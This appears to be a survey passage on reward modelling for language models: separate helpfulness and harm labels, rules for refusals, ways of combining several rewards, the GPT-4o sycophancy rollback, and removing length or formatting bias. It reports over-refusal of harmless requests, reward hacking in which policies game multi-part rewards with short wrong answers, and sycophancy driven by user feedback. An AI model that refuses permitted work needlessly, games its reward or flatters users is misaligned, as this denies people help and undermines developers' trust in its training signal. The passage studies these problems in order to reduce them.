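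This resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that people's ratings of different attributes mostly reflect one common perceived quality. As in that study, the cause could be a halo effect or real differences in quality. GPT-5.5 judged one criterion at a time here, but a halo effect is still possible because the model could form the same general impression each time it read the response.

The result also depends on the assumption that better responses are more likely to pass every criterion. This is reasonable for accuracy and completeness, but it would fail for a rubric that included both "gives the full technical account" and "uses only words a child knows". Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several quality targets for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

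They also trained policies with the inferred quality as the reward. Compared with adding up points, this raised the share of criteria satisfied by only 1.7 percentage points for one small model, and the difference was at most 0.2 points for two others. The rubrics mainly measure quality.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

A reward model may pick the response that fits the context from a pair even if the policy trained against it never writes such a response. Most of the evidence on policies is about when and how to refuse, which is only one part of appropriateness.

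An early example is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Raters first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, raters can rank a detailed answer higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness, without having to decide which matters more.

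The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a second one, the cost model, whose scores are positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. The labels fix the zero point, which rankings alone can't do. Policy training raises the reward while trying to keep the average cost below a limit.

Raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on a single overall preference. Some of their disagreement about the overall preference seems to come from weighing helpfulness and safety differently, although the gap of 5 to 7 points is fairly small.

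After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher on helpfulness, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original model. This suggests that the model didn't become safer by refusing everything, but Dai and colleagues' main results don't include how often it refused harmless requests.

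The improvement over three rounds also reflects new prompts and new data. For a closer comparison, the researchers had the first round's responses relabelled with one overall preference and trained a policy on those labels. That policy became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a follow-up with more data, also found that policies trained on separate labels did better, in both helpfulness and harmlessness. In both studies, the separate-label training also used safety labels and a cost limit, so separation alone may not explain the gain.

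The raters judged harm from the question and the answer, without a description of the product. Separate labels would therefore help less where harm depends on the application, as in the InstructGPT team's example of toxic text.

### Rules for different kinds of refusal

OpenAI went further by writing down which kind of response each kind of request should get. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, distinguish three:

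- A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help.
- A soft refusal also declines, but with more care. In a conversation about self-harm, for example, it acknowledges the user's emotional state.
- For everything else, the model should comply. This includes requests that only look dangerous, such as classifying a harmful text.

A language model then checks simple propositions about each response, such as whether it apologises, refuses or criticises the user. The category of the request determines which combination is best. Refusing counts in favour of a response to a request for criminal advice, but against a response to a harmless question. The propositions describe the response and the rules determine whether it's appropriate, much as the same complexity score could count for or against an explanation of the cat. The final reward is an ordinary helpfulness reward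 plus a weighted sum of these judgements.

The researchers compared three large policies. They judged the responses without knowing which policy had written each one, and also used an automatic check based on the same propositions.

| Training data | Unsafe responses, human check | Needless refusals, human check | Unsafe responses, automatic | Needless refusals, automatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
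| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| Plus human safety ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.1% |

The policy trained with human safety ratings avoided nearly all unsafe responses but refused about one harmless request in seven. The policy trained with rules avoided most of those refusals but gave more unsafe responses. On real requests that a filter had flagged as unsafe, 4.0% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 0.2% for the policy trained with human ratings. Which policy is better depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than a needless refusal.

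The first policy trained on the human ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because the data contained too few examples of refusals ranked low. Mu and colleagues corrected this before the final comparison, but the remaining gap may still partly reflect the mix of examples. More direct evidence comes from adding the rules to the reward model trained on the human ratings. This reduced needless refusals by 16% in a smaller policy.

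Some human raters also overlooked context. For requests about self-harm, they favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people elsewhere. A written rule could prevent this, but only if its author considered where users live. The rules here depend on the content of the request, so the same request gets the same treatment in every product unless someone rewrites the rules.

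### Refusals since 2025

A fixed choice between complying and refusing works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two requests for the same information about a firing circuit for fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model supplied exact specifications when the request was worded like an engineering problem, but refused when the user bluntly asked how to light the material.

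Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores each response separately for safety and helpfulness. A response can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by declining and offering a useful alternative. GPT-5 responded to the first version of the fireworks request by withholding the specifications and pointing to safety standards and certified equipment.

A controlled test compared two models that had the same architecture and amount of safety training, and differed only in whether that training used refusals or safe completions. Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

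This is some of the best evidence that separate scores can improve how a policy behaves. It doesn't isolate their effect, because the new training also used different example answers and rewarded helpful refusals for the first time. Helpfulness improved most on malicious requests, which the older policy tended to refuse flatly, with a gain of over one point on a four-point scale.

The method partly avoids having to judge the setting. If the model can't tell whether the user is a professional or an arsonist, it gives an answer that would be acceptable for both, although a licensed technician might reasonably want more than that answer provides.

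Refusals can also be inappropriate for reasons unrelated to dangerous information. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested seven model families on requests for help getting around a rule. Some rules were fair, while others were absurd, came from someone without the authority to impose them, or deserved an exception. The models often refused even when there was no good reason to follow the rule.

Tone can be scored separately too. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-level scale of refusals, from a direct answer to a response that scolds the user or rejects even safe parts of the request. On harmless prompts, the method averages an ordinary reward with the verdict of a judge that checks only for refusals.

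### Following a system prompt

Developers usually describe a deployed product's setting in the system prompt, so tests of whether models follow system prompts most closely resemble the forum and tutor examples. These tests measure behaviour directly, but they can't show whether separating feedback on content quality from feedback on contextual appropriateness would improve it, because they compare finished models whose training differs in many ways.

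*SpecEval* (2025) used language models to judge whether each company's models follow that company's published guidelines. Compliance rates were 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The guidelines differ between companies, so a lower rate may partly reflect stricter guidelines.

*Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (August 2026) reported much lower scores for 16 models that handle both images and text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the highest overall score for following system messages, at 36.2%. Following them also seemed to reduce quality. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the underlying tasks fell from 83.1% by default to 52.4% with the benchmark's system messages. In one group of cases, larger Qwen3-VL models were worse at following the system message, with scores falling from 19.1% for the 2B model to 8.4% for the 32B model. The paper attributes this to the larger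 models being better at following the user.

Training data could address this more directly. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for guiding a model as it writes, uses pairs in which both responses answer the user's instruction, but the losing one follows a different system message. The losing response may be just as well written, so a reward model has to use the system message to pick the winner. The simple explanation would win in the tutor's pair, and the technical one would win in the forum's.

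## Combining separate scores into one reward

A developer who scores quality and contextual appropriateness separately, with attribute heads or written rules, still has to combine the two scores for policy training, and the rule for combining them can undo the separation. Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average responses more likely.

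### Sums, constraints and gates

Suppose Response 1 has a quality score of 9 and an appropriateness score of 2, while Response 2 has 6 and 7. With equal weights, their rewards are 5.5 and 6.5, so the policy learns to write Response 2. But if the policy finds a version of Response 1 with a quality score of 14, perhaps by adding detail that the reward model scores highly, that version gets a reward of 8 and beats Response 2, even though its appropriateness score is still 2.

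Giving appropriateness more weight only delays this. Response 2 scores higher again when appropriateness has more than about 62% of the weight, but if the quality score then rises to 20, that weight has to exceed 74%. Bradley–Terry rewards have no upper limit, so a high enough quality score could in principle outweigh appropriateness at any fixed weight below 100%.

A constraint sets a minimum for one score and maximises the other. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general form, in which some objectives have thresholds and training subtracts each threshold from the corresponding reward. For an appropriateness threshold of 5, the training reward is

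quality + μ × (appropriateness − 5)

Training raises the multiplier μ while the policy falls short of the threshold and lowers it otherwise. When Response 1's quality is 14, Response 2 gets the higher combined reward once μ exceeds 1.6.

However, the threshold usually applies to the policy's average, as the cost limit does in Safe RLHF. A policy that writes Response 1 40% of the time and Response 2 60% of the time has an average appropriateness of exactly 5. Its average quality is 9.2, compared with 6 for a policy that always writes Response 2. Maximising quality under this constraint therefore favours the mixed policy, even though it gives some users the unsuitable response.

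A gate applies to each response separately. With a gate at 5, the reward is the response's quality score if its appropriateness score is at least 5, and zero otherwise.

| Rule | Response 1 (9 and 2) | Response 2 (6 and 7) | Response 1 after optimisation (14 and 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 5.5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Constraint, with μ = 2 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Gate at 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

### What a gate costs

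Small errors in the appropriateness score matter much more with a gate than with an equal-weight sum. A one-point error changes the sum by half a point, but it can make a response fail the gate and lose its entire reward. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the gate's threshold is 5, a response that should score 5.5 will fail about 31% of the time, and one that should score 4.5 will pass equally often.

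The gate also gives no reward for improving appropriateness above the threshold. A response with quality 6.1 and appropriateness 5 gets a higher reward than one with quality 6 and appropriateness 10, so training can push the policy towards appropriateness scores just above the threshold, where scoring errors do the most damage. Below the threshold, appropriateness scores of 1 and 4.9 both get zero reward. If every response in a GRPO group fails, they all have the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The policy can also still hack the appropriateness score.

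Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tried to shorten responses without making them worse by applying a length penalty only to responses whose reward was above a hard threshold. Every threshold they tried gave worse results than ordinary GRPO, and the responses became shorter than the starting model's. They attribute this to the sudden jump at the threshold. But their gate switched on a penalty, so a response could lose reward by getting slightly better, which wouldn't happen with a gate on appropriateness.

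### Multiplying the scores

One method multiplies the task reward by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the response gets longer. Shortening a bad response then adds almost nothing to its reward, because its task reward is close to zero. Adding a separate reward for brevity would instead reward shortening equally in good and bad responses. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 45.2% with multiplication and 39.6% with ordinary GRPO, and multiplication used about a third fewer tokens.

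In the worked case, multiplying quality by appropriateness gives 18 for Response 1, 42 for Response 2 and 28 for the optimised Response 1. This order is right, but a quality score above 21 would reverse it. Multiplication is therefore a soft gate, since a low appropriateness score reduces the reward but a high enough quality score can make up for it.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe a soft gate used in the AI search feature of the Chinese platform RedNote. They multiply a weighted average of scores for softer aims, such as usefulness and conciseness, by the geometric mean of several scores for bottom-line requirements. These requirements include factual grounding, correct formatting and declining to answer when the retrieved evidence is insufficient, so they cover parts of both quality and appropriateness.

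A small constant keeps a single zero from reducing the whole reward to zero, which makes the gate less strict than it sounds. If one of three bottom-line scores is 0 and the others are 1, the response keeps about 21% of its reward. If one of seven were 0 and the others 1, it would keep about 52%.

Policies trained with the gated reward scored higher on avoiding hallucination (0.984 against 0.971) and using evidence (0.709 against 0.586) than policies trained with a weighted sum, and slightly lower on basic answer quality. The reward system itself produced these scores, but human experts also preferred the gated model in blind comparisons with other methods on 1,000 queries.

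Wu and colleagues say that the weighted sum sacrifices the bottom line for softer aims, yet the model trained with it beat the starting model on all three groups of bottom-line scores. In a live test, the rate at which users searched again was 2.81% lower with the gated model than with the earlier production model, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

### When the total rises and accuracy falls

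A weighted sum can give the same total to very different sets of scores. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (September 2026) examine how this affects training in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They gave responses to mathematics problems up to one point each for correctness, format and length. A correct answer that fails on format and length gets one point, as does a wrong answer that meets only the format requirement, so the policy update treats them identically.

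With equal weights, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which earn two of the three points. A long attempt earns all three if it succeeds, but it may hit the 3,000-token limit and earn nothing. If those were the only two outcomes, it would have to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to earn more on average. None of the three rewards was faulty in itself, and each had a maximum of 1, so capping the scores doesn't prevent the problem.

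Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. It raises the weight of a reward whose average is below the others, whose scores vary a lot, or which has stopped improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.2 while format and length average 0.95. If AMRP used only the averages, accuracy would get a weight of about 2.5 and the other two about 0.25 each. The short wrong answer would then earn 0.5 points, and a correct answer that failed on format and length would earn 2.5.

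The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. The third row comes from a separate experiment with fixed weights.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed, accuracy counts double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Training with equal weights made the model much worse at mathematics than before. Doubling the weight on accuracy helped only partly, perhaps because a wrong answer with full marks for format and length still tied with a correct answer that earned no marks for either.

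AMRP gave the best accuracy but scored about 24 points lower than equal weights on format and length. Its plain average across the three scores was also lower (66.8 against 75.4). AMRP counts as an improvement because accuracy matters most in mathematics, but its default formula increases the pressure on whichever score lags, regardless of how important that score is.

Yuan and colleagues also trained models on the HelpSteer2 prompts, using ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. This setup is closer to ordinary human feedback, and AMRP raised the average score only slightly, from 78.9 to 79.5 for one model and from 81.0 to 81.6 for another. They attribute the small gain to the three scores mostly rising together, which leaves little imbalance to correct. ArmoRM also supplied the evaluation scores, and the main results come from single training runs, so a difference this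 small may not reflect a real improvement.

### When the second reward is easier to earn

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training AI agents, describes the same weakness in a reward with one term for correctness and four for good behaviour, such as avoiding redundant steps. The points for behaviour are often easier to earn, so a model can collect them and neglect correctness.

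*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified form of GRPO. The policy can aim for a primary reward, such as correctness, or an auxiliary one, such as brevity. In one example, a policy that aims for brevity is always brief and is correct 10% of the time, so its two rewards average 0.55. A policy that aims for correctness is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time, for an average of 0.505. Training therefore favours brevity.

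They prove that this happens whichever aim the policy starts with, under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one. The proof assumes that a policy aiming for the auxiliary reward always earns it, and it models the average training update rather than the noisy updates of a real run.

Their remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), makes credit for the auxiliary reward conditional on the primary one. Write P for the primary reward and A for the auxiliary reward, each 0 or 1:

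reward = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a correct, brief response earns a reward of 1, a correct but long one earns 0.5, and a brief but wrong one earns 0. In the example, aiming for correctness now earns 0.505 on average, and aiming for brevity earns 0.10.

Li and colleagues tested these rules on mathematics with two auxiliary rewards, one for responses under 200 tokens and one for negative final answers. The second reward is deliberately flawed, since only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. "Solved" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts. The results below are for Qwen3-4B.

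| Reward | Brevity: solved | Brevity: average tokens | Negative answers: solved | Negative answers: share negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| 90% correctness, 10% auxiliary | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| Minimum of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% | 76.1% |
| Constraint | 22.2% | 9 | 4.0% | 91.9% |
| TAG | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4.1% |

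The 90/10 weighting looks safe for negative answers in this table, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved only 4.0% of the problems with it. Weights tuned on one model could therefore work badly on another. The constraint did no better than equal weights.

The failure of the minimum rule matters most for a gate on appropriateness. When both rewards are 0 or 1, taking the minimum is the same as gating correctness on brevity, because a correct answer earns a reward only if it is short. Before training, only 0.3% of the model's responses were both correct and short. A nine-token guess was probably the easiest way to earn any reward. A gate on appropriateness could fail similarly if bland replies pass easily and good ones rarely do.

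TAG puts the gate on correctness instead, so it protects quality. With λ = 1, an accurate but wholly inappropriate response would still earn half the full reward. Li and colleagues assume that one reward deserves priority, and they leave cases with several primary rewards to future work. Quality and appropriateness may both be primary, because failing on either can make a response unusable.

TAG chooses the primary reward by training the policy briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. This method picked correctness in every experiment. It might be less reliable when one of the rewards measures appropriateness, since learning to write for ten-year-olds could legitimately require a large change.

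### ENCORE's entropy-based weights

Developers can also base the weights on how informative each score seems to be. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. They measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is highest when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale and zero when they are all the same. On one dataset, rules with higher entropy tended to be less accurate at picking the response that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.96.

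ENCORE therefore gives rule k a weight proportional to

e^(−H_k / 2)

where H_k is the rule's entropy. If two rules have entropies of 0.5 and 2.5, their weights are about 73% and 27%.

On RewardBench's safety questions, ENCORE reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a trained gate like ArmoRM's. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one group of questions that a model shouldn't answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Li and colleagues didn't train a policy with ENCORE, so these figures don't show whether the weights would still work well when a policy is optimised against the combined reward.

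Low entropy also doesn't always mean a rule is useful. A rule that gave every response the same rating would have zero entropy and receive the largest weight, even though it couldn't distinguish between responses. The supporting theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns rules that fail to rate correct responses above incorrect ones, and a constant rule also fails to do this.

ENCORE and AMRP also tend to weight scattered scores in opposite ways. ENCORE lowers their weight on the assumption that the spread is noise, while AMRP raises it on the assumption that the policy hasn't yet mastered that reward. Either assumption could hold for an appropriateness score, which might vary because the judge is unreliable or because the policy sometimes writes for the wrong audience.

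### Rescaling each score within a group

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) introduces GPRL, which uses a preference model to compare responses along three axes learned from preference data. These roughly correspond to helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. GPRL rescales the scores on each axis separately, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within a group of responses, then adds them using weights that depend on the prompt.

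They give a condition under which this resists a policy that exploits one axis. Compared with a balanced policy, suppose the exploiting policy gains on one axis and loses on all the others. GPRL prefers the balanced policy if

weighted losses on the other axes > weighted gain on the exploited axis

With equal weights, a gain of 2 on verbosity outweighs losses of 0.8 on each of the other two axes, which total only 1.6, so the exploit still works. Losses of 1.2 each would total 2.4 and stop it.

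This condition just means that one weighted sum is smaller than another, so it offers no protection by itself. Rescaling provides the protection by limiting how much any axis can contribute. In a group of eight responses, no rescaled score can exceed about 2.6.

With two responses, rescaling gives Response 1 +1 for quality and −1 for appropriateness, and Response 2 the reverse. Raising Response 1's quality score from 9 to 14 doesn't change these values, so the policy gains nothing by inflating it. But with equal weights the two responses tie, even though Response 1 has an appropriateness score of only 2. Rescaling would also treat a difference of 0.1 in appropriateness the same as a difference of 5.

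GPRL adds a controller that measures how much of the variation in scores comes from each axis. If one axis starts to dominate, the controller lowers its weight and keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The controller can respond to an exploit only if one of the learned axes represents it. Even then, optimisation may shift to another feature (bias substitution).

Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Rescaling all the axes together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about 4 points and made responses longer. The controller added 3.7 points after three passes through the training data and 8.7 after five.

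Separate rescaling isn't always reliable. Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments included MO-GRPO, which also rescales each reward within a group before adding the rewards together. It solved 21.7% of problems with the brevity reward and 2.1% with the reward for negative answers. GPRL's learned axes and controller may explain why it did better, but nobody has tested it with an auxiliary reward that is so easy to earn.

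### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case in which combining reward signals may have gone wrong in a deployed product. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data.

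Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

Adding a new signal can change which response gets the higher reward, even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose an honest response gets 8 from the primary signal and 4 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. The honest response ranks higher on the primary signal alone. If the developer adds user approval at half the weight, the flattering response scores 10.5 and the honest one scores 10.

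OpenAI's account fits this pattern but doesn't establish it. The company says that the choice of reward signals and their relative weights shape a model's behaviour, but it didn't publish the weights or the formula, or explain what the primary signal measured. It attributes the weakening to the changes as a whole, not to thumbs ratings alone, and says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. A thumbs-up, like the raters' preferences, also mixes judgments of content quality and contextual appropriateness.

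A gate would have needed a sycophancy score, which OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations didn't include. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and launched the update.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. The first change adjusts the weighting of feedback, while the launch checks apply to the model as a whole and can block its release.

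## Whether removing surface features reduces reward hacking

A policy can exploit any rule for combining scores by finding an easy way to raise one of them. Changing surface features such as length, formatting and tone is often the easiest way. Developers have therefore tried to remove the effect of these features from the reward before training the policy, so that padding a response, for example, no longer raises its score. This reduces reward hacking only if the policy doesn't find another feature to exploit instead.

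### Why a single score is easy to exploit

The general case for separation is that a single score for many aims hides which of them a response has met. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this objective compression. In one of the survey's examples, a flawed reward model gives the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. If fabricating is easier, training pushes the policy towards it.

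The survey uses the term "survivor features" for traits, such as verbosity and deferential phrasing, that still affect the score after compression because they are easy to detect. These traits often accompany good responses in the training data. But strong optimisation leads the policy to write responses unlike any in that data, and the traits may no longer indicate quality in these new responses.

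Wang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. It explains why a single score is vulnerable, but it doesn't establish that two scores are safer, since each still combines several aims. Most of the methods below only isolate and discard a surface feature, leaving everything else, including quality and contextual appropriateness, combined in one score.

### ODIN's two heads

ODIN, an early example from 2024, has a reward model with separate components for quality and length, according to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Training penalises the correlation between the quality score and length, and the developer then discards the length score. If a response leads another by one point, with 0.7 from length and 0.3 from quality, the policy is rewarded only for the 0.3.

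Results after policy training are mixed. ODIN's policy did about as well as RRM's on MT-Bench, but the policy in Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning test had a falling gold score by the end. That policy was apparently exploiting something other than length, although the experiment didn't show what it was.

### Making length harder to detect

A correlation penalty can also miss nonlinear relationships between length and reward. If a reward model gives 0 to a 100-word response, 1 to a 200-word response and 0 to a 300-word response, the correlation between length and reward is zero, even though length completely determines the reward.

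Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, whatever the shape of the relationship. Their method, DIR, aims to maximise

I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(preference; b)

where I is mutual information, b records which response is longer, and λ sets the strength of the debiasing. Neither term can be calculated exactly. For the first, Li and colleagues use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For the second, they train a small classifier to tell which response is longer from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two. They train the classifier and the reward model in turn, with the reward model learning to make the classifier's task harder. If the representations reveal nothing about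 which response is longer, the preference can't depend on it either.

They then trained policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks, along with the individual results for TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, and RACE, which tests reading comprehension.

| Reward | Average accuracy | TriviaQA | RACE |
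| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 62.8% | 32.6% | 66.5% |
| Open Skywork reward model | 63.3% | 49.0% | 53.9% |
| Fixed length penalty | 61.4% | 47.2% | 78.9% |
| DIR | 66.2% | 55.9% | 62.0% |

DIR had the best average, but about three-quarters of its gain over the baseline came from TriviaQA, and its accuracy on RACE fell by more than four points. On ArenaHard, its policy beat the baseline in 54.3% of comparisons while writing shorter responses (679 tokens on average, compared with 754). Adding the same debiasing term to DPO also made responses slightly shorter and raised the win rate from 44.1% to 49.1%.

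The policies improved, but DIR removed only a small part of the reward model's dependence on length. On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.53 to 0.47.

The main tests of sycophancy and formatting evaluate only the reward model, not a policy trained with it. After Li and colleagues added examples that favoured bold text to the training data, an ordinary reward model preferred the bold version of a response 89.0% of the time. DIR reduced this to 51.2%, close to the ideal 50%.

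They also tried removing length and sycophancy together, after adding a flattering phrase to some of the training responses. The table shows the version in which they altered 40% of the responses.

| Features removed | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy when the worse response flatters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.48 | 82.6% |
| Length | 0.42 | – |
| Sycophancy | – | 88.6% |
| Both | 0.44 | 84.4% |

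Removing both features together was less effective for each one than removing it alone, but it still improved on the ordinary model for both and gave the highest overall accuracy on RM-Bench.

### Separating features without naming them

ODIN and DIR need someone to name the feature in advance. RRM and CARP avoid this by using other prompts or responses, while CausalRM, the method that Yang and colleagues introduce, tries to divide the reward model's internal representation into a part that matters for the reward and a part that doesn't. It works as follows:

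1. An encoder converts the representation of a prompt and response into two parts.
2. The reward head sees only the first part and learns to predict raters' preferences from it. A penalty limits how much information this part can hold.
3. Another network tries to predict the preferences from the second part, and the encoder learns to make it fail.
4. A decoder reconstructs the original representation from both parts, which discourages the encoder from simply discarding information.

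Yang and colleagues call the first part causal, but the procedure can't distinguish features that cause preferences from features that consistently correlate with them. If the longer response usually won in the training data, length helps to predict the preferences, so step 2 favors keeping it in the first part and step 3 removes it from the second. The limit on information makes the first part less likely to retain length, but also less likely to retain real signs of quality that predict preferences only weakly.

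The method nevertheless did well after policy training. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that change the reward model's representation without dividing it in this way.

| Reward model | Accuracy at choosing the better solution | Accuracy of the trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
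| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

Mathematics is a good test of reward hacking because the right answers are known. The policy's accuracy was 66.9% before reinforcement learning. With CausalRM, predicted reward tracked accuracy throughout training. The policies trained with the other reward models became less accurate to varying degrees as training went on. InfoRM had the largest gap, with predicted reward diverging sharply from accuracy. But CausalRM led GoalRM by only 1.5 points, so most of this benefit is possible without dividing the representation.

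In open-ended dialogue, a language model judge preferred the CausalRM policy in 54.8% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 12.1%, and the rest were ties. Yang and colleagues also found that CausalRM's rewards varied little with response length and that adding a stock phrase reduced its accuracy only slightly. But they measured both on fixed sets of responses, so these tests don't show whether the policy itself wrote less padding or flattery.

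InfoRM was only 1.8 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model on fixed pairs of solutions, but the policy trained with it was almost 20 points less accurate than the one trained with the ordinary model.

### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study what happens to a policy after a developer removes one surface feature from its reward. They use a simple operation, called a projection, to represent many such methods. The developer first approximates the reward on a fixed set of responses as

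reward ≈ g₁ · length + g₂ · confidence + … + remainder

The weights g₁ and g₂ come from a linear regression. To remove length, the developer subtracts its term:

new reward = reward − g₁ · length

If g₁ is 0.5 per 100 words, a 300-word response with a reward of 4 now gets 2.5. On the responses used for the regression, the weight on length is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged, so the method will always appear to work when tested on those responses.

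The policy, however, learns to write different responses. Length, confidence and accuracy may be related differently in those responses, so the same subtraction can have other effects. Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes by what happens to the true reward, meaning what the developer actually wants, and to other features that don't contribute to it:

| True reward | Other surface features don't change | Another surface feature changes |
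| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a category for methods whose outcome depends on which fixed set of responses the developer used, such as one labelled by people or one labelled by a language model.

The right-hand column includes any change in another surface feature, so it is broader than the word "substitution" suggests. If penalising length also makes responses less flattering, that counts as redirection under this definition, although most developers would welcome it.

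Surface features tend to occur together. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter on average than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Penalising length could therefore favour responses that tell people what they want to hear.

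### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't always distinguish successful mitigation from substitution or overcorrection, even if the test includes the true reward of every response.

An example with three features illustrates the proof. The reward model adds up length, confidence and accuracy, but only accuracy contributes to the true reward. On the test set the features are uncorrelated, so removing length leaves a reward equal to confidence plus accuracy.

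Suppose a developer uses this new reward to train four policies. The starting policies differ only in how length is related to the other features. In one, longer responses tend to be less accurate, perhaps because they ramble. In another, longer responses tend to be more accurate because they include their working. The table compares training with the new reward to training with the old one, with β = 1.

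| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

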